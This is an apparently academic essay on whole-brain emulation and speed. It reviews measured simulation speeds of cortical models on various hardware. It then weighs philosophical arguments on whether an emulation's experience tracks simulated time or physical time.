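Hardware could matter to experience for two different reasons. If experience needs physical circuits that act on one another, an analogue machine might qualify but a digital one would not. If it needs physical durations close to a brain's, the analogue machine is far too fast, but a digital one at k = 1 could have roughly the right timing.

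Giving every neuron its own circuit limits the size of the network that the hardware can run. Most researchers use the same model of a small patch of cortex as a benchmark, and BrainScaleS can so far run only a reduced version of it. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, has 256 synapses for each neuron circuit, whereas a neuron in the benchmark has 3,880 on average. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

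Some machines designed to resemble a brain are digital rather than analogue. SpiNNaker, which comes up often in this literature, is a digital computer made of many small processors, and its loops consist of stored values, just as NEST's do.

### Measured speeds

Most papers report a real-time factor, which is physical time divided by simulated time. It is the inverse of k, so a lower number means a faster simulation. The terminology can mislead, since *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) uses "sub-realtime" for a simulation that runs faster than the brain.

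The usual benchmark is the cortical microcircuit, a model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. It contains about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When its designers introduced it in 2014, simulating one second of its activity took several minutes. Senk and colleagues collected later results on conventional processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). Schöfmann and colleagues hold the current record, using four Graphcore IPUs, which are AI chips with a small, fast memory beside each core.

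Researchers have also simulated much larger models. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a mouse cortex that ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, gave its speed to GeekWire. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reviews earlier runs, including one with 1.86 billion neurons on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer. The human-scale model, by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses.

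| Model | Machine | Real-time factor | k | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical microcircuit | SpiNNaker, first attempt | 20 | 0.05 | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical microcircuit | 12 conventional computers | 2.465 | 0.41 | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical microcircuit | SpiNNaker, improved software | 1 | 1 | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical microcircuit | 2 newer conventional computers | 0.53 | 1.9 | Senk and colleagues |
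| Cortical microcircuit | 1 GPU | 0.272 | 3.7 | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical microcircuit | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 20 | Senk and colleagues |
| Cortical microcircuit | 4 IPUs | 0.044 | 22.7 | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| Reduced microcircuit | BrainScaleS (analogue) | 0.0001 | 10,000 | Senk and colleagues |
| Mouse cortex, about 10 million neurons | Fugaku | at most 32 | at least 0.031 | GeekWire |
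| 1.86 billion neurons | K computer | 2,481.66 | 0.0004 | *Digital Twin Brain* |
| Human-scale model, 86 billion neurons | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 118.8 | 0.015 to 0.008 | Lu and colleagues |

Every entry with k above 1 models a tiny patch of cortex. Still, the large simulations have improved a great deal. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, an older simulator called C2 took 65 seconds to simulate one second of a rat-scale brain with 57.76 million neurons. Lu and colleagues also took 65 seconds per simulated second, but with about 1,500 times as many neurons firing at a similar rate, though each neuron had far fewer synapses.

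The range in the last row reflects how active the model was. A simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30, because more spikes mean more messages to send and deliver. Computing time can also vary between steps for the same reason, which is why *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* distinguishes true from mean real time. A simulator achieves mean real time if a whole run takes as long as the activity it simulates. To achieve true real time, it must process all of a step's spikes before the next step is due. Unless the machine waits after quiet steps, an emulation's k would vary with its brain activity, and a burst of intense activity would take longer to run than a calm stretch of the same simulated length.

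CerebroSim is larger still, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Feng and colleagues report a computing time of about 2,900 seconds for its main stage. Calculating k requires dividing the simulated time that stage covered by this computing time.

### None of these is an emulation of a person

The model by Lu and colleagues comes closest to a copy of a particular brain, because they based its structure on brain scans of one team member. But the scans show only how much grey matter is in each small volume of the brain and roughly how strongly the volumes are connected. The program fills in the synapses at random to fit those estimates. Neurons in the cortex receive 1,000 synapses on average, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real neurons may have as many as 10,000. The synapses don't change with experience, so the model cannot learn.

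The model also leaves out synaptic delays. This is a serious omission for recurrent processing theory, because those delays partly determine when feedback begins. A human-scale model without them can show how fast a computer might process that many neurons, but we shouldn't expect its feedback to arrive when a brain's would.

Lu and colleagues also tested the model on a visual task, in which the scanned person rated how pleasant some pictures were. They estimated the input to the model's visual cortex from that person's brain scans, not from the pictures themselves, and let the activity spread. The resulting signals correlated with the real ones at 0.53 on average across the brain. Ratings predicted from the simulated activity correlated with the person's actual ratings at 0.575, though the model is still far from seeing a picture and liking it.

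CerebroSim has synaptic delays, but it generates its connections at random from statistical rules. To save memory, it can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires and then discard them, using a fixed seed to get the same synapses every time. In this mode, the program keeps only the rules and seed needed to regenerate a feedback connection between spikes.

The mouse model has more biological detail, with hundreds of compartments in each neuron, but it lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave). Arkhipov told GeekWire that the project shows only that such simulations are technically feasible, and that biological realism would take far more experimental data and modelling work. The microcircuit has simpler neurons and random connections based on data from rats and cats. Zanichelli and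 colleagues consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental obstacle than hardware, and say that nobody yet knows which details a faithful emulation would need. If it needs many more than today's models contain, each simulated second will take more computing than the table suggests.

### What limits the speed

Simulators spend most of their time fetching synapses from memory and moving spikes between processors, which is slow because a neuron's targets are scattered across the machine. Arithmetic rarely limits their speed. In the IPU simulation, updating the neurons took less time than any other phase.

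Adding processors helps only up to a point. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs from four to eight, the microcircuit slowed from k = 22.7 to 15.6 at best. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) reports that newer versions of NEST cut the time for delivering spikes within the microcircuit by 45 per cent. In large simulations, the exchange of spikes between computers then became the greater obstacle as researchers added more computers. Spike messages are also small. In CerebroSim they average 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes.

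Senk and colleagues quantify how hard it would be to reach k = 100, a speed many modellers want. At that speed, each 0.1 ms step must finish in one microsecond. Sending a message between two computers takes about 5 microseconds on an older fast network and 0.5 on a modern one, so even the modern network leaves little time for anything else. GPUs add another fixed delay of at least 2.5 microseconds to start each piece of work. A simulator that starts four pieces per step needs at least 10 microseconds to do so, so it cannot go much beyond k = 10 however powerful the GPU is.

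Energy is another constraint. The IPUs use about 13 nanojoules to deliver one spike across one synapse. Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain, so the chips use at least 17,000 times as much. As a rough illustration, suppose a human-scale model has 100 trillion synapses, each carrying one spike per simulated second. At 13 nanojoules per delivery, it would draw 1.3 megawatts at k = 1 and 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large power station, at k = 1000.

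### How fast could an emulation run?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that emulations could eventually run at least a million times faster than brains. He gives two arguments in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*. The first is that signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second in nerve fibres but at about half the speed of light on a circuit board, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delays limit an emulation's speed, an emulation on brain-sized hardware could run faster than a brain by the same ratio, and one on smaller hardware could run faster still.

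Hanson's second argument starts from the time needed to compute when a neuron fires. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 ms to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 of these switching times, it would take 15 billionths of a second, and the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. The estimate assumes that such a program exists, that different neurons can be simulated in parallel, and that energy and cooling are cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. Hanson accepts that the fastest economical speed could be lower if these assumptions fail.

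The energy assumption is a large one. At the IPUs' energy per delivery, the human-scale model above would draw 1.3 terawatts at k = 1,000,000, as much as a thousand large power stations produce. Hardware would first have to become far more efficient, though the brain's energy use suggests that large improvements are possible.

Hanson's speed would also rule out NEST's way of exchanging spikes, unless the machine were very small. At k = 1,000,000, a 1 ms communication interval lasts one nanosecond, in which a signal at half the speed of light travels 15 cm, about the length of a human brain. With an interval of 0.1 ms, the signal travels only 1.5 cm. A brain-sized machine could still work if it kept closely connected neurons near each other, as the brain does, so that only slow connections had to cross it.

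The second argument also uses the switching times of single circuits, which are much shorter than a processor's clock cycles. At 3 gigahertz, a common processor speed today, 10,000 clock cycles take 3.3 microseconds. If a program needed that long to compute each neuron's 20 ms reaction, and every neuron had its own processor, the emulation would run at about k = 6000. That is far below Hanson's million, but more than 250 times faster than the best digital simulation of the microcircuit.

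## The case that experience follows simulated time

At k = 6000, an emulation would run through a day of simulated time in 14.4 seconds. If experience follows simulated time, it would experience a whole day in that time. The case for this view starts from the equations that describe a cortex, which a uniform change of speed barely alters.

### Rescaling a cortex

Suppose the activity of a cortex obeys

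x'(t) = F(x(t), x(t − d), u(t))

Here x(t) is the complete state of the cortex at time t, including every membrane voltage and synaptic strength, and x'(t) is how fast that state is changing. The term x(t − d) is the state a short time d earlier, which matters because signals take time to arrive. A real cortex has a different delay for each connection, but one is enough to show the principle. The sensory input is u(t), and F is the rule that determines x'(t) from x(t), x(t − d) and u(t).

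Now let a second system pass through the same states k times as fast, so that y(t) = x(kt). By the chain rule, y'(t) is k times x'(kt), and the cortex's own rule gives x'(kt) from x(kt), x(kt − d) and u(kt). The first of these is y(t). The second is y(t − d/k), because k times (t − d/k) is kt − d. Therefore

y'(t) = k · F(y(t), y(t − d/k), u(kt))

The rule F is unchanged, but the k in front multiplies every rate, and the delay shrinks from d to d/k. The input must also arrive k times as fast, which is easy to arrange in a simulated world but hard in ours.

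At k = 1000, a membrane that took 20 ms to settle takes 20 microseconds, and a feedback signal that took 6 ms takes 6 microseconds. In both systems, feedback takes 0.3 of the membrane's settling time. If a synapse strengthens when two neurons fire within 40 ms of each other, that window becomes 40 microseconds, and the feedback still arrives well inside it. Firing thresholds are voltages, so they don't change. A neuron that fired because feedback reached it before its earlier excitation had faded will still fire, for the same reason. If recurrent processing theory requires an exchange defined by its order, effects and relative timing, the fast system has that exchange whenever the original did.

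Random noise builds up in proportion to the square root of time, so over a period a thousand times shorter, noise of the same strength would build up to only about 1/32 as much. To keep the noise in proportion, a builder would have to multiply its strength by √k. A program that generates noise for each simulated step does this automatically, but an analogue circuit has its own noise, which may not scale this way.

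With that qualification, the second equation applies literally to accelerated analogue hardware. If BrainScaleS copied its neurons perfectly, its voltages would follow the equation continuously at k = 10,000. The voltages stored in a digital machine do not, because they change in jumps and at different moments. The states the machine computes do fit the equation, up to small numerical errors, once we label each with its simulated time. For a digital emulation, the argument must therefore also assume that experience depends on those states and how they affect one another, not on what the circuits do in between.

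The second equation also describes the original cortex in a different unit of time. At k = 1000, it is the original equation with time counted in thousands of seconds. We can't tell from the equation alone whether it describes a cortex running a thousand times too fast or an ordinary one in unusual units. We would need a clock outside the cortex. Every ratio inside the system is the same, so if speed affects experience, the absolute rate must make the difference by itself.

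### Creatures in time-lapse

Ned Block gave an early argument that a mind's speed is irrelevant in "Troubles with Functionalism" (1978), excerpted as *The China Brain*. He imagines a billion people with two-way radios who together carry out the steps of a human mind for an hour and control an artificial body. One objection is that the system would be too slow for anyone to talk to or play bridge with. Block replies that we might meet creatures who look almost inanimate to us, but who turn out, in time-lapse films, to be telling one another that they can make sense of us only by watching films of us greatly slowed down. "To take time scale as at all important", he writes, "seems crudely behavioristic."

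That is a fair reply to the would-be bridge players. Their objection is about how well the system's speed matches ours, and a mismatch depends as much on our speed as on the system's. The reply has less force against someone who thinks neurons must affect one another within a certain number of physical milliseconds, because that claim is about what happens inside the system. Lamme makes a claim of this kind in his footnote about plants, and if he is right, some of Block's creatures could hold conversations without feeling anything.

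Block's aim was not to defend emulated minds but to show that functionalism implies his billion people with radios would have experiences, which he finds absurd. Functionalists could easily have denied this implication if slowness ruled out having a mind. Block therefore grants that a slow system can have a mind, but not that the right organisation is enough for one. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he now sees a compelling alternative to functionalism in the view that consciousness requires the biological processes underlying the brain's computations.

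In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, the physicist Igor Salom (2020) argues that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be "arbitrarily slow", because the agents can perceive the passage of time only relative to other events in the simulation. He imagines running the simulation on a wooden machine that computes by marking Xs and Os in the sand of an enormous beach. A tenth of a simulated second might take a thousand years, which makes k about 3 × 10⁻¹². By his reasoning, a simulated man who catches his finger in a door would still be in pain at this speed.

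Salom thinks this is a problem for his starting assumption that classical physics can explain consciousness. He also argues that a machine that only copied out the marks from an earlier run would have to produce the same pain, because it would move the sand in the same way. Anyone who thinks that experience follows simulated time must either accept that the beach would suffer or give a reason other than its speed to deny it. They can still deny that the copying machine would produce pain.

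Salom's step from "undetectable from inside" to "no difference in experience" also depends on his earlier argument that, if physicalism is true, two agents who behave alike must either both have experience or both lack it. He leaves open whether their experiences are alike in detail, so his argument doesn't establish how long the pain feels.

### Slowing a mind by degrees

The philosopher David Chalmers defends a principle that could support a stronger claim. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he argues that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). A system's functional organisation is specified by its components, their possible states, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. This specification fixes the order of events but not how fast they happen.

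Chalmers adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time in question, since otherwise he would share an organisation with his sleeping twin. Taken strictly, this condition excludes most comparisons between speeds. If a brain and an emulation at k = 0.5 start together in the same state, after one second the emulation has only reached the state the brain was in at half a second. The natural fix is to match each state of the emulation with the same state of the brain, whenever each occurs. This still excludes the sleeping twin, but it assumes that physical timing is irrelevant, so we can't use the revised principle to prove it.

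Chalmers argues for the principle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same local job. If the resulting robot has no experience, then experience either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. A sudden disappearance would be an arbitrary break unlike anything else in nature. If experience faded, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink where he says he sees bright red, and feel a twinge where he complains of a throbbing headache. Joe is rational and functions normally, yet he would be mistaken about everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade.

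We can do the same with speed. We start with an emulation that is conscious at k = 1, in a simulated world that slows down with it, and lower k by 1 per cent at a time. After 688 steps, k is just below 0.001. The scaling equation implies that the emulation says and does the same things at every stage. If it feels nothing at the end, then either a 1 per cent change switched its experience off, or its experience faded while it went on describing a vivid headache. An operator could also switch between k = 1 and k = 0.001 every few simulated seconds. If the slower speed were too slow for experience, the emulation's experience would switch on and off mid-sentence without its noticing.

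This version replaces no neurons, so it avoids the dispute about whether chips can take their place. But anyone who thinks no computer could be conscious will still reject its starting point.

Mogensen shows in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the original argument can be resisted given two assumptions: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure. The first assumption applies easily to speed. At some range of speeds, it may be indeterminate whether the emulation is conscious. If so, the emulation need never be both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about what it feels. Holism seems harder to apply, because slowing affects every part of the emulation equally and never leaves it half converted.

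### What unchanged reports can show

The emulation's reports are not independent evidence. The scaling equation guarantees them, whatever the emulation feels. Let R be its report that the headache throbbed for ten minutes, as usual. Bayes's theorem gives

P(same | R) / P(different | R) = [P(R | same) / P(R | different)] × [P(same) / P(different)]

where "same" and "different" refer to its experience at the new speed. Both probabilities in the first bracket are 1, so the report leaves the odds where they were. A million slow emulations all saying the same thing would not move them either.

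The argument therefore rests on Chalmers's premise that a rational being with no malfunction isn't badly wrong about its own experience. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024) describes the original argument as enticing but unsuccessful. One difficulty is that introspection may be separate from the experience it gathers information about, so it could give the same answer at every speed even if the experience changed. Alternatively, an introspective judgement may contain the experience it is about. The judgement then couldn't be wrong in this way, but the faded Joe would no longer be making the same judgement as before, even though he used the same words. Also, everything we know about the reliability of introspection comes from people whose brains run at about the same speed.

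The premise is weaker still when applied to duration. Suppose the slow emulation does feel its headache, but the ten minutes feel like a week. It is then wrong only about how long the headache feels. Mogensen's example of a woman who takes six minutes of pain for five suggests that people can make this kind of mistake. A mistake by a factor of a thousand is much harder to believe, but a defender of physical time could say that each 1 per cent step adds only a little to it. The gradual argument therefore offers better support for the claim that a slow emulation feels something than for the claim that its headache feels ten minutes long.

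Anyone who rejects the argument has to accept that the emulation's experience would change in a way that could make no difference to anything it ever said, remembered or learned. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, accepts this. He expects a simulated brain to claim that nothing has changed since it was uploaded, though its experience may have a different "texture", and he thinks hardware with different delays, timing or geometry could alter the experience further. He argues that physicalists have to agree, because allowing a significant physical change without a mental one would amount to dualism.

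I think that is too quick.

Özkural himself notes that we don't count a computer's power supply as part of its computation. A physicalist could treat clock speed the same way, and hold that a mental state is a physical state whose identity depends on its place in a pattern. Using the word "significant" assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

### What a simulation has to realise

Kanai and Ma (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* that whether a simulated brain is conscious depends on what the machine running it shares with the brain. They are replying to the many people who infer that a simulated brain isn't conscious from the fact that a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. They say a machine implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the computation's states and would change in the same way for all relevant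 inputs and disturbances, not only those in one actual run. The machine intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also real divisions in the machine that affect its behaviour, rather than groupings an observer has chosen.

For a machine M to realise the organisation of a brain B, there must be a one-to-one matching h between their states, with further matchings for inputs, interventions (such as stimulating a neuron) and readouts (such as recording from one). Writing Δ for the rule that gives the next state, Kanai and Ma require that

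h(Δ_B(s, a, ω)) = Δ_M(h(s), h_A(a), h_Ω(ω))

where s is a state of the brain, a is an intervention and ω is an input. We can advance the brain one step and look up the matching machine state, or look up the match first and then advance the machine, and the result must be the same. The match must also extend to what would have happened under other interventions, and the parts responsible for those responses must be in use on the actual run. Finally, the machine must include whatever in the body or surroundings belongs to the organisation in question. If experience depends only on this organisation, a machine that realises it has the same experience. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this conclusion follows almost immediately from their definitions.

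They illustrate the condition with a system of two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1:

x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if its two terms differ and 0 if they are equal, and the output is x. If x starts at 1, y starts at 0 and the input u stays at 0, the output alternates between 1 and 0. If an engineer sets y to 1 while x is 1, both variables stay at 1 and the output stops alternating. A machine with one register for each variable behaves this way whether it updates every microsecond or every hour.

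A table listing the correct output for every possible history of inputs would give the same outputs as the recurrent system, but it contains no y for the engineer to set. An unfolded, purely feedforward version contains a separate y for each step, so holding y at 1 would mean holding all of them. Kanai and Ma conclude that neither has the internal organisation of the recurrent system. This is a good answer to the unfolding argument of Doerig and colleagues for anyone who, like Lamme, cares about what happens between input and output. The condition also excludes Salom's copying machine, which copies the next row from the old record even if someone changes a mark in the current row.

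The condition can be hard to meet for reasons unrelated to speed. CerebroSim, for example, can discard its synapses and regenerate them when a neuron fires, which leaves no lasting synapse for an engineer to weaken. Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary digital computer satisfies the condition depends on how it is organised.

As Kanai and Ma work it out, the condition doesn't require a machine to preserve physical timing, because their t counts steps of no assigned length. But they also compare whole sequences of responses over time, and they match states, inputs, interventions and readouts but not times. If t counted physical seconds, the slow emulation would fail the condition, because one second after the same stimulus it would be only a millisecond into its response. To let it pass, we would also have to match time t in the brain with time t/k in the machine. This addition is mathematically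 trivial, but a defender of physical time would refuse to grant it. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have extended their results to continuous time.

They also allow that timing may matter. If consciousness depends on energy flow or temporal continuity, they say, those features are part of the organisation a machine must preserve. Replying to Block, they suggest that many such bizarre systems lack, among other things, the "temporal density" of a brain. A slow emulation also lacks this density if it is measured in events per physical second, but has as much as the brain if it is measured in events per simulated second.

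### Algorithm or physical exchange?

How recurrent processing theory should treat physical time depends partly on what "recurrence" means. An algorithm is recurrent if it feeds its earlier results back into the same operation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) assesses AI systems using neuroscientific theories of consciousness, and people discussing this approach often look for recurrence in the algorithm. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes "algorithmic recurrence", in a limited sense, to LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a memory forward from each word to the next. It says that a single pass through a transformer, the design behind most current language models, is not recurrent. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) also counts LSTMs as recurrent. An LSTM is recurrent in this algorithmic sense on any chip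 and at any clock speed.

Other recent descriptions of the theory fit this reading. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls it a computational functionalist theory and says the relevant function lies partly in "causal topology", roughly the pattern of which parts affect which. That pattern is the same at every k. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a "pure" version with no commitment to biological realism, in which structured feedback that reworks information is enough to make consciousness possible.

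On the algorithmic reading, a faithful emulation has recurrent processing at any speed. But Kanai and Ma's pair of binary variables has it too, and hardly anyone would call that pair conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that recurrence also occurs in brain circuits that have no association with consciousness. The theory must therefore specify which recurrence counts. If it requires recurrence that groups features into a scene, a slow or fast emulation still qualifies. If it requires a minimum physical rate, a slow emulation might not.

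Alternatively, "recurrence" could mean that signals physically travel from one part to another and back. This reading separates analogue machines like BrainScaleS from digital ones, whatever their speed. It would count against the view that experience follows simulated time only if it also limited the speed of the exchange, and Lamme gives no such limit.

His evidence can't be used to choose between the two readings, because in a brain the algorithm and the physical exchange always occur together. His explanation of why recurrence matters fits the algorithmic reading somewhat better, since a program can do grouping and binding.

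### One headache at three speeds

If experience follows simulated time, an emulation that sees a lamp come on, feels a headache begin and then hears a telephone will have those experiences in that order at k = 0.001, 1 and 1000. Each experience will be as vivid and feel as long at one speed as at another. If the emulation's specious present is half a second of simulated time, it would last more than eight minutes of physical time at k = 0.001 and half a millisecond at k = 1000.

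An engineer who watched the slow machine for one second would see only one simulated millisecond. She would be wrong to conclude that the emulation felt nothing, just as she would be wrong to conclude this about a person after watching their brain for a millisecond. On the fast machine, the whole ten-minute headache would be over in 0.6 seconds, before she could ask about it.

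## The case that physical time matters

Some people would say that a headache lasting 0.6 seconds of physical time is hardly a headache, however long it lasts on the model's clock. They might think that neurons must exchange signals within a fixed span of physical time, or that a computation done at the wrong moment is the wrong computation. Others think that only living or lifelike things can feel, or that experience depends on the hardware's own physics, whatever program it runs. People often treat these views as one because they all conflict with treating a mind as just a sequence of steps. The table shows what each view implies for a digital emulation whose simulated surroundings change speed with it.

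| What experience requires | k = 0.001 | k = 1 | k = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent exchange within a fixed span of physical time | No experience | Experience possible | Possible only if the span has no minimum |
| A computation that meets its deadlines | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Living or lifelike processes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The right physical causes or fields in the hardware | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |

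Speed is decisive only for the view in the top row. These views are about whether the slow emulation feels anything, so none of them implies that its ten-minute headache would feel like a week. That conclusion needs a further premise, that an experience feels as long as the physical process behind it lasts.

### A fixed window

Suppose recurrent signals produce an experience only if the whole exchange takes between W_min and W_max of physical time. An exchange that lasts D in simulated time lasts D/k on the machine, so the emulation qualifies when

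D/W_max ≤ k ≤ D/W_min

If the exchange lasts 100 ms and the window is, say, 50 to 500 ms, k must lie between 0.2 and 2. A slower emulation would have only scattered fragments of processing, and a faster one would finish the exchange too soon.

The upper limit has some intuitive appeal. A lamp's colour and shape seem to belong to a single experience, so it is natural to think that the processes behind them must happen at roughly the same time. At k = 0.001, a feedback signal that takes 6 ms at normal speed takes six seconds to arrive, which seems too long to meet that condition. The lower limit is harder to argue for.

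Writers on consciousness have more often hinted at a fixed window than defended one. Lamme's footnote about plants and supercomputers is one hint. Another is in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence? A Framework for Classifying Objections and Constraints*, where Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) ask whether Block's case of a billion people with radios shows that no engineered system can be conscious, or only that there are limits on the "spacing and timing" of its computations.

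A defender has to explain where the window's limits come from. Brain tissue, the obvious candidate, can't set a limit in physical milliseconds. Late feedback has little effect in a brain because the earlier signal's effect on the neuron has faded, but by the scaling equation, slowing an emulation slows the fading and the feedback by the same factor.

Alternatively, the limits could come from a basic law that links physical processes to experience and contains a length of time as a constant. Such a law isn't absurd, since physics has constants that nobody can derive from anything deeper, but the familiar ones don't suggest a value near 100 ms. For example, light crosses a human brain in half a nanosecond, which is 200 million times shorter. The law would also make our consciousness look like luck, because natural selection favoured brains that could keep up with predators and prey, and those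 brains would happen to run at a speed that allowed experience.

Variation in signal timing within and between real brains already counts against a narrow window. Within one visual cortex, horizontal fibres carry recurrent signals about ten times more slowly than feedback fibres. A mouse's brain is roughly a tenth as long as ours, so at equal conduction speeds a signal crosses it in about a tenth of the time. Young children's nerve fibres have less insulation than adults' and conduct more slowly. If all these brains are conscious, the window must be wide enough to include timings that differ by about a factor of ten.

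A wide window is still possible. A window from 10 ms to one second would probably include every brain just mentioned, and would still exclude a 100 ms exchange at k = 0.001 or k = 1000. The brains in these comparisons also differ in size and wiring as well as speed. Cooling slows many of a brain's processes together, so it comes closer to uniform scaling, but only over a small range.

### Deadlines

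In the 1990s, the cognitive scientists Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected that computational models of the mind list the steps of a mental process without explaining when each one happens. They preferred dynamical models, which use differential equations to describe continuous change. The neuroscientist Anil Seth recounts van Gelder's example of the governor on a steam engine in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, calculating a correction and moving the valve. The governor calculates nothing, and it works only because it responds quickly enough for the engine it controls.

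In *Computing in the nick of time* (2023), Ritchie and Klein describe several replies to van Gelder and Port. Daniel Weiskopf treats timing as a detail of how hardware carries out a computation, and therefore not part of a computational explanation. Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini think timing matters a great deal in a physical computer, but only because it restricts which physical systems can carry out a given abstract computation. Ritchie and Klein argue that these replies underrate timing because, for some tasks, getting the timing right is part of what it means to do the task.

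Their example is the Atari 2600 version of Pac-Man, written for an early home games console. The television's beam drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds. The console had no dedicated video memory, and its graphics chip was designed to draw backgrounds whose left and right halves matched. Once a player had eaten dots on only one side of the maze, the program had to change the chip's settings while the beam was partway across the screen. Even the right values would have produced the wrong picture if they had arrived too early or too late. The programmers could meet these deadlines only by making the dots rectangular.

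One objection is that time could be part of the answer. The machine would compute the pair (A, T), where T is when A is due, and the computation itself would remain timeless. Ritchie and Klein reply that stating when an answer is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it on time. They also deny that their argument would make cost or beauty part of a computation, because an ugly, expensive adding machine can still add correctly.

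The 63.6 microseconds mattered only because televisions drew lines at that rate, so Ritchie and Klein's description of real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time does not support a fixed window. If someone emulated the console, the television and the player together at k = 0.001, the simulated beam would take 63.6 ms of physical time to draw each line. The program would still change the settings when the beam was halfway across, and the game would be the same.

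Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain, too, may be a computing system with real-time deadlines. Some would be internal, because feedback has to reach neurons while they are still active. Others come from the world, as when a hand has to close just as a ball arrives. Internal deadlines scale with k, but external ones don't unless the world is simulated too. If we connected the slow emulation to a robot body in our world, a ball half a second away would arrive after half a simulated millisecond, before the emulation's visual cortex could respond. At k = 1000, the ball would take more than eight simulated minutes to arrive. The fast emulation would have time to catch it, but its body would seem to it almost frozen.

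A person who reacts too slowly to catch a ball is still conscious, so an argument from deadlines to experience needs a further step. Campero and colleagues consider the possibility that physical time constrains consciousness itself. They classify fourteen objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, the steps that connect them, or its physical structure, and grade them by how much they would rule out. Objections in the weakest grade challenge only computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on computational organisation. Stronger objections imply that digital consciousness would be hard to achieve, or impossible.

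Campero and colleagues treat physical time as an objection about steps and give it the weakest grade. The objection conflicts with computational functionalism as strictly defined, because the standard definition of an algorithm includes the order of its steps but not how long they take. It is still compatible with the broader idea behind functionalism, because a richer account of computation could include timing. Digital machines can keep time, so a digital mind remains possible.

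If the classification is right, an emulation with a body in our world might need to run at k = 1. It might also need to hold that speed at every step, not only on average. Neither requirement would apply to an emulation in a simulated world.

In a footnote, Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm laid out on a wall. The description preserves the order of the states, yet the two seem importantly different. This is some reason to think a computation must unfold in time, but it doesn't show that the computation must do so at a particular rate, since a slow computer still runs the algorithm.

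### Living brains and digital clocks

Seth draws a stronger contrast between brains and algorithms. He writes that there could be "a microsecond or a million years" between two steps of an algorithm and it would still be the same computation. For living things, he argues, time is continuous and inescapable because they must constantly resist decay. He adds that experience flows instead of jumping from one state to the next, so an account of the mind as a sequence of states leaves out something essential.

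Seth uses the million years to object to the idea that consciousness is an algorithm. His objection applies to an emulation at k = 1 as well as to a slow one, since both run algorithms. He argues that a simulated brain will be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation, which he doubts. He grants that he has no conclusive argument that consciousness requires life, and he doesn't rule out artificial consciousness in other kinds of machine.

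A longer paper by Seth, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives a reason to doubt that anyone could change a mind's speed by moving it to new hardware. Ordinary software can outlast any machine that runs it, but keeping it separable from the hardware takes constant error correction, which uses energy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls computing that cannot be separated from its hardware "mortal computation". Seth argues that brains use so little energy that any computations they perform are probably mortal. An emulation would then perform a different computation from the brain's, however fast it ran. This evidence is indirect, because a brain could save energy by relying closely on its material, and another machine might still reproduce the pattern of its activity using more energy.

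Decay gives a physical reason for a minimum speed, which the fixed window did not. Heat and chemistry break down a cell's proteins however slowly the brain is thinking. Suppose a cell can repair damage ten times faster than it occurs. If all the cell's own processes slowed to a thousandth of their normal speed (k = 0.001) at the same temperature, damage would occur a hundred times faster than the cell could repair it. A warm living brain therefore couldn't run a thousand times slower for long. But this limit is a condition for staying alive, and it doesn't apply to a digital emulation, which doesn't have to rebuild its own chips.

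The argument from the flow of experience gives no reason to single out slow emulations, because a simulator that updates its neurons every 0.1 ms moves in jumps at every speed. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that the properties of a process need not match the properties of what it represents, so a process that moves in jumps may also be able to represent smooth change. Lamme, who thinks that consciousness comes in snapshots, would reject the premise that experience flows.

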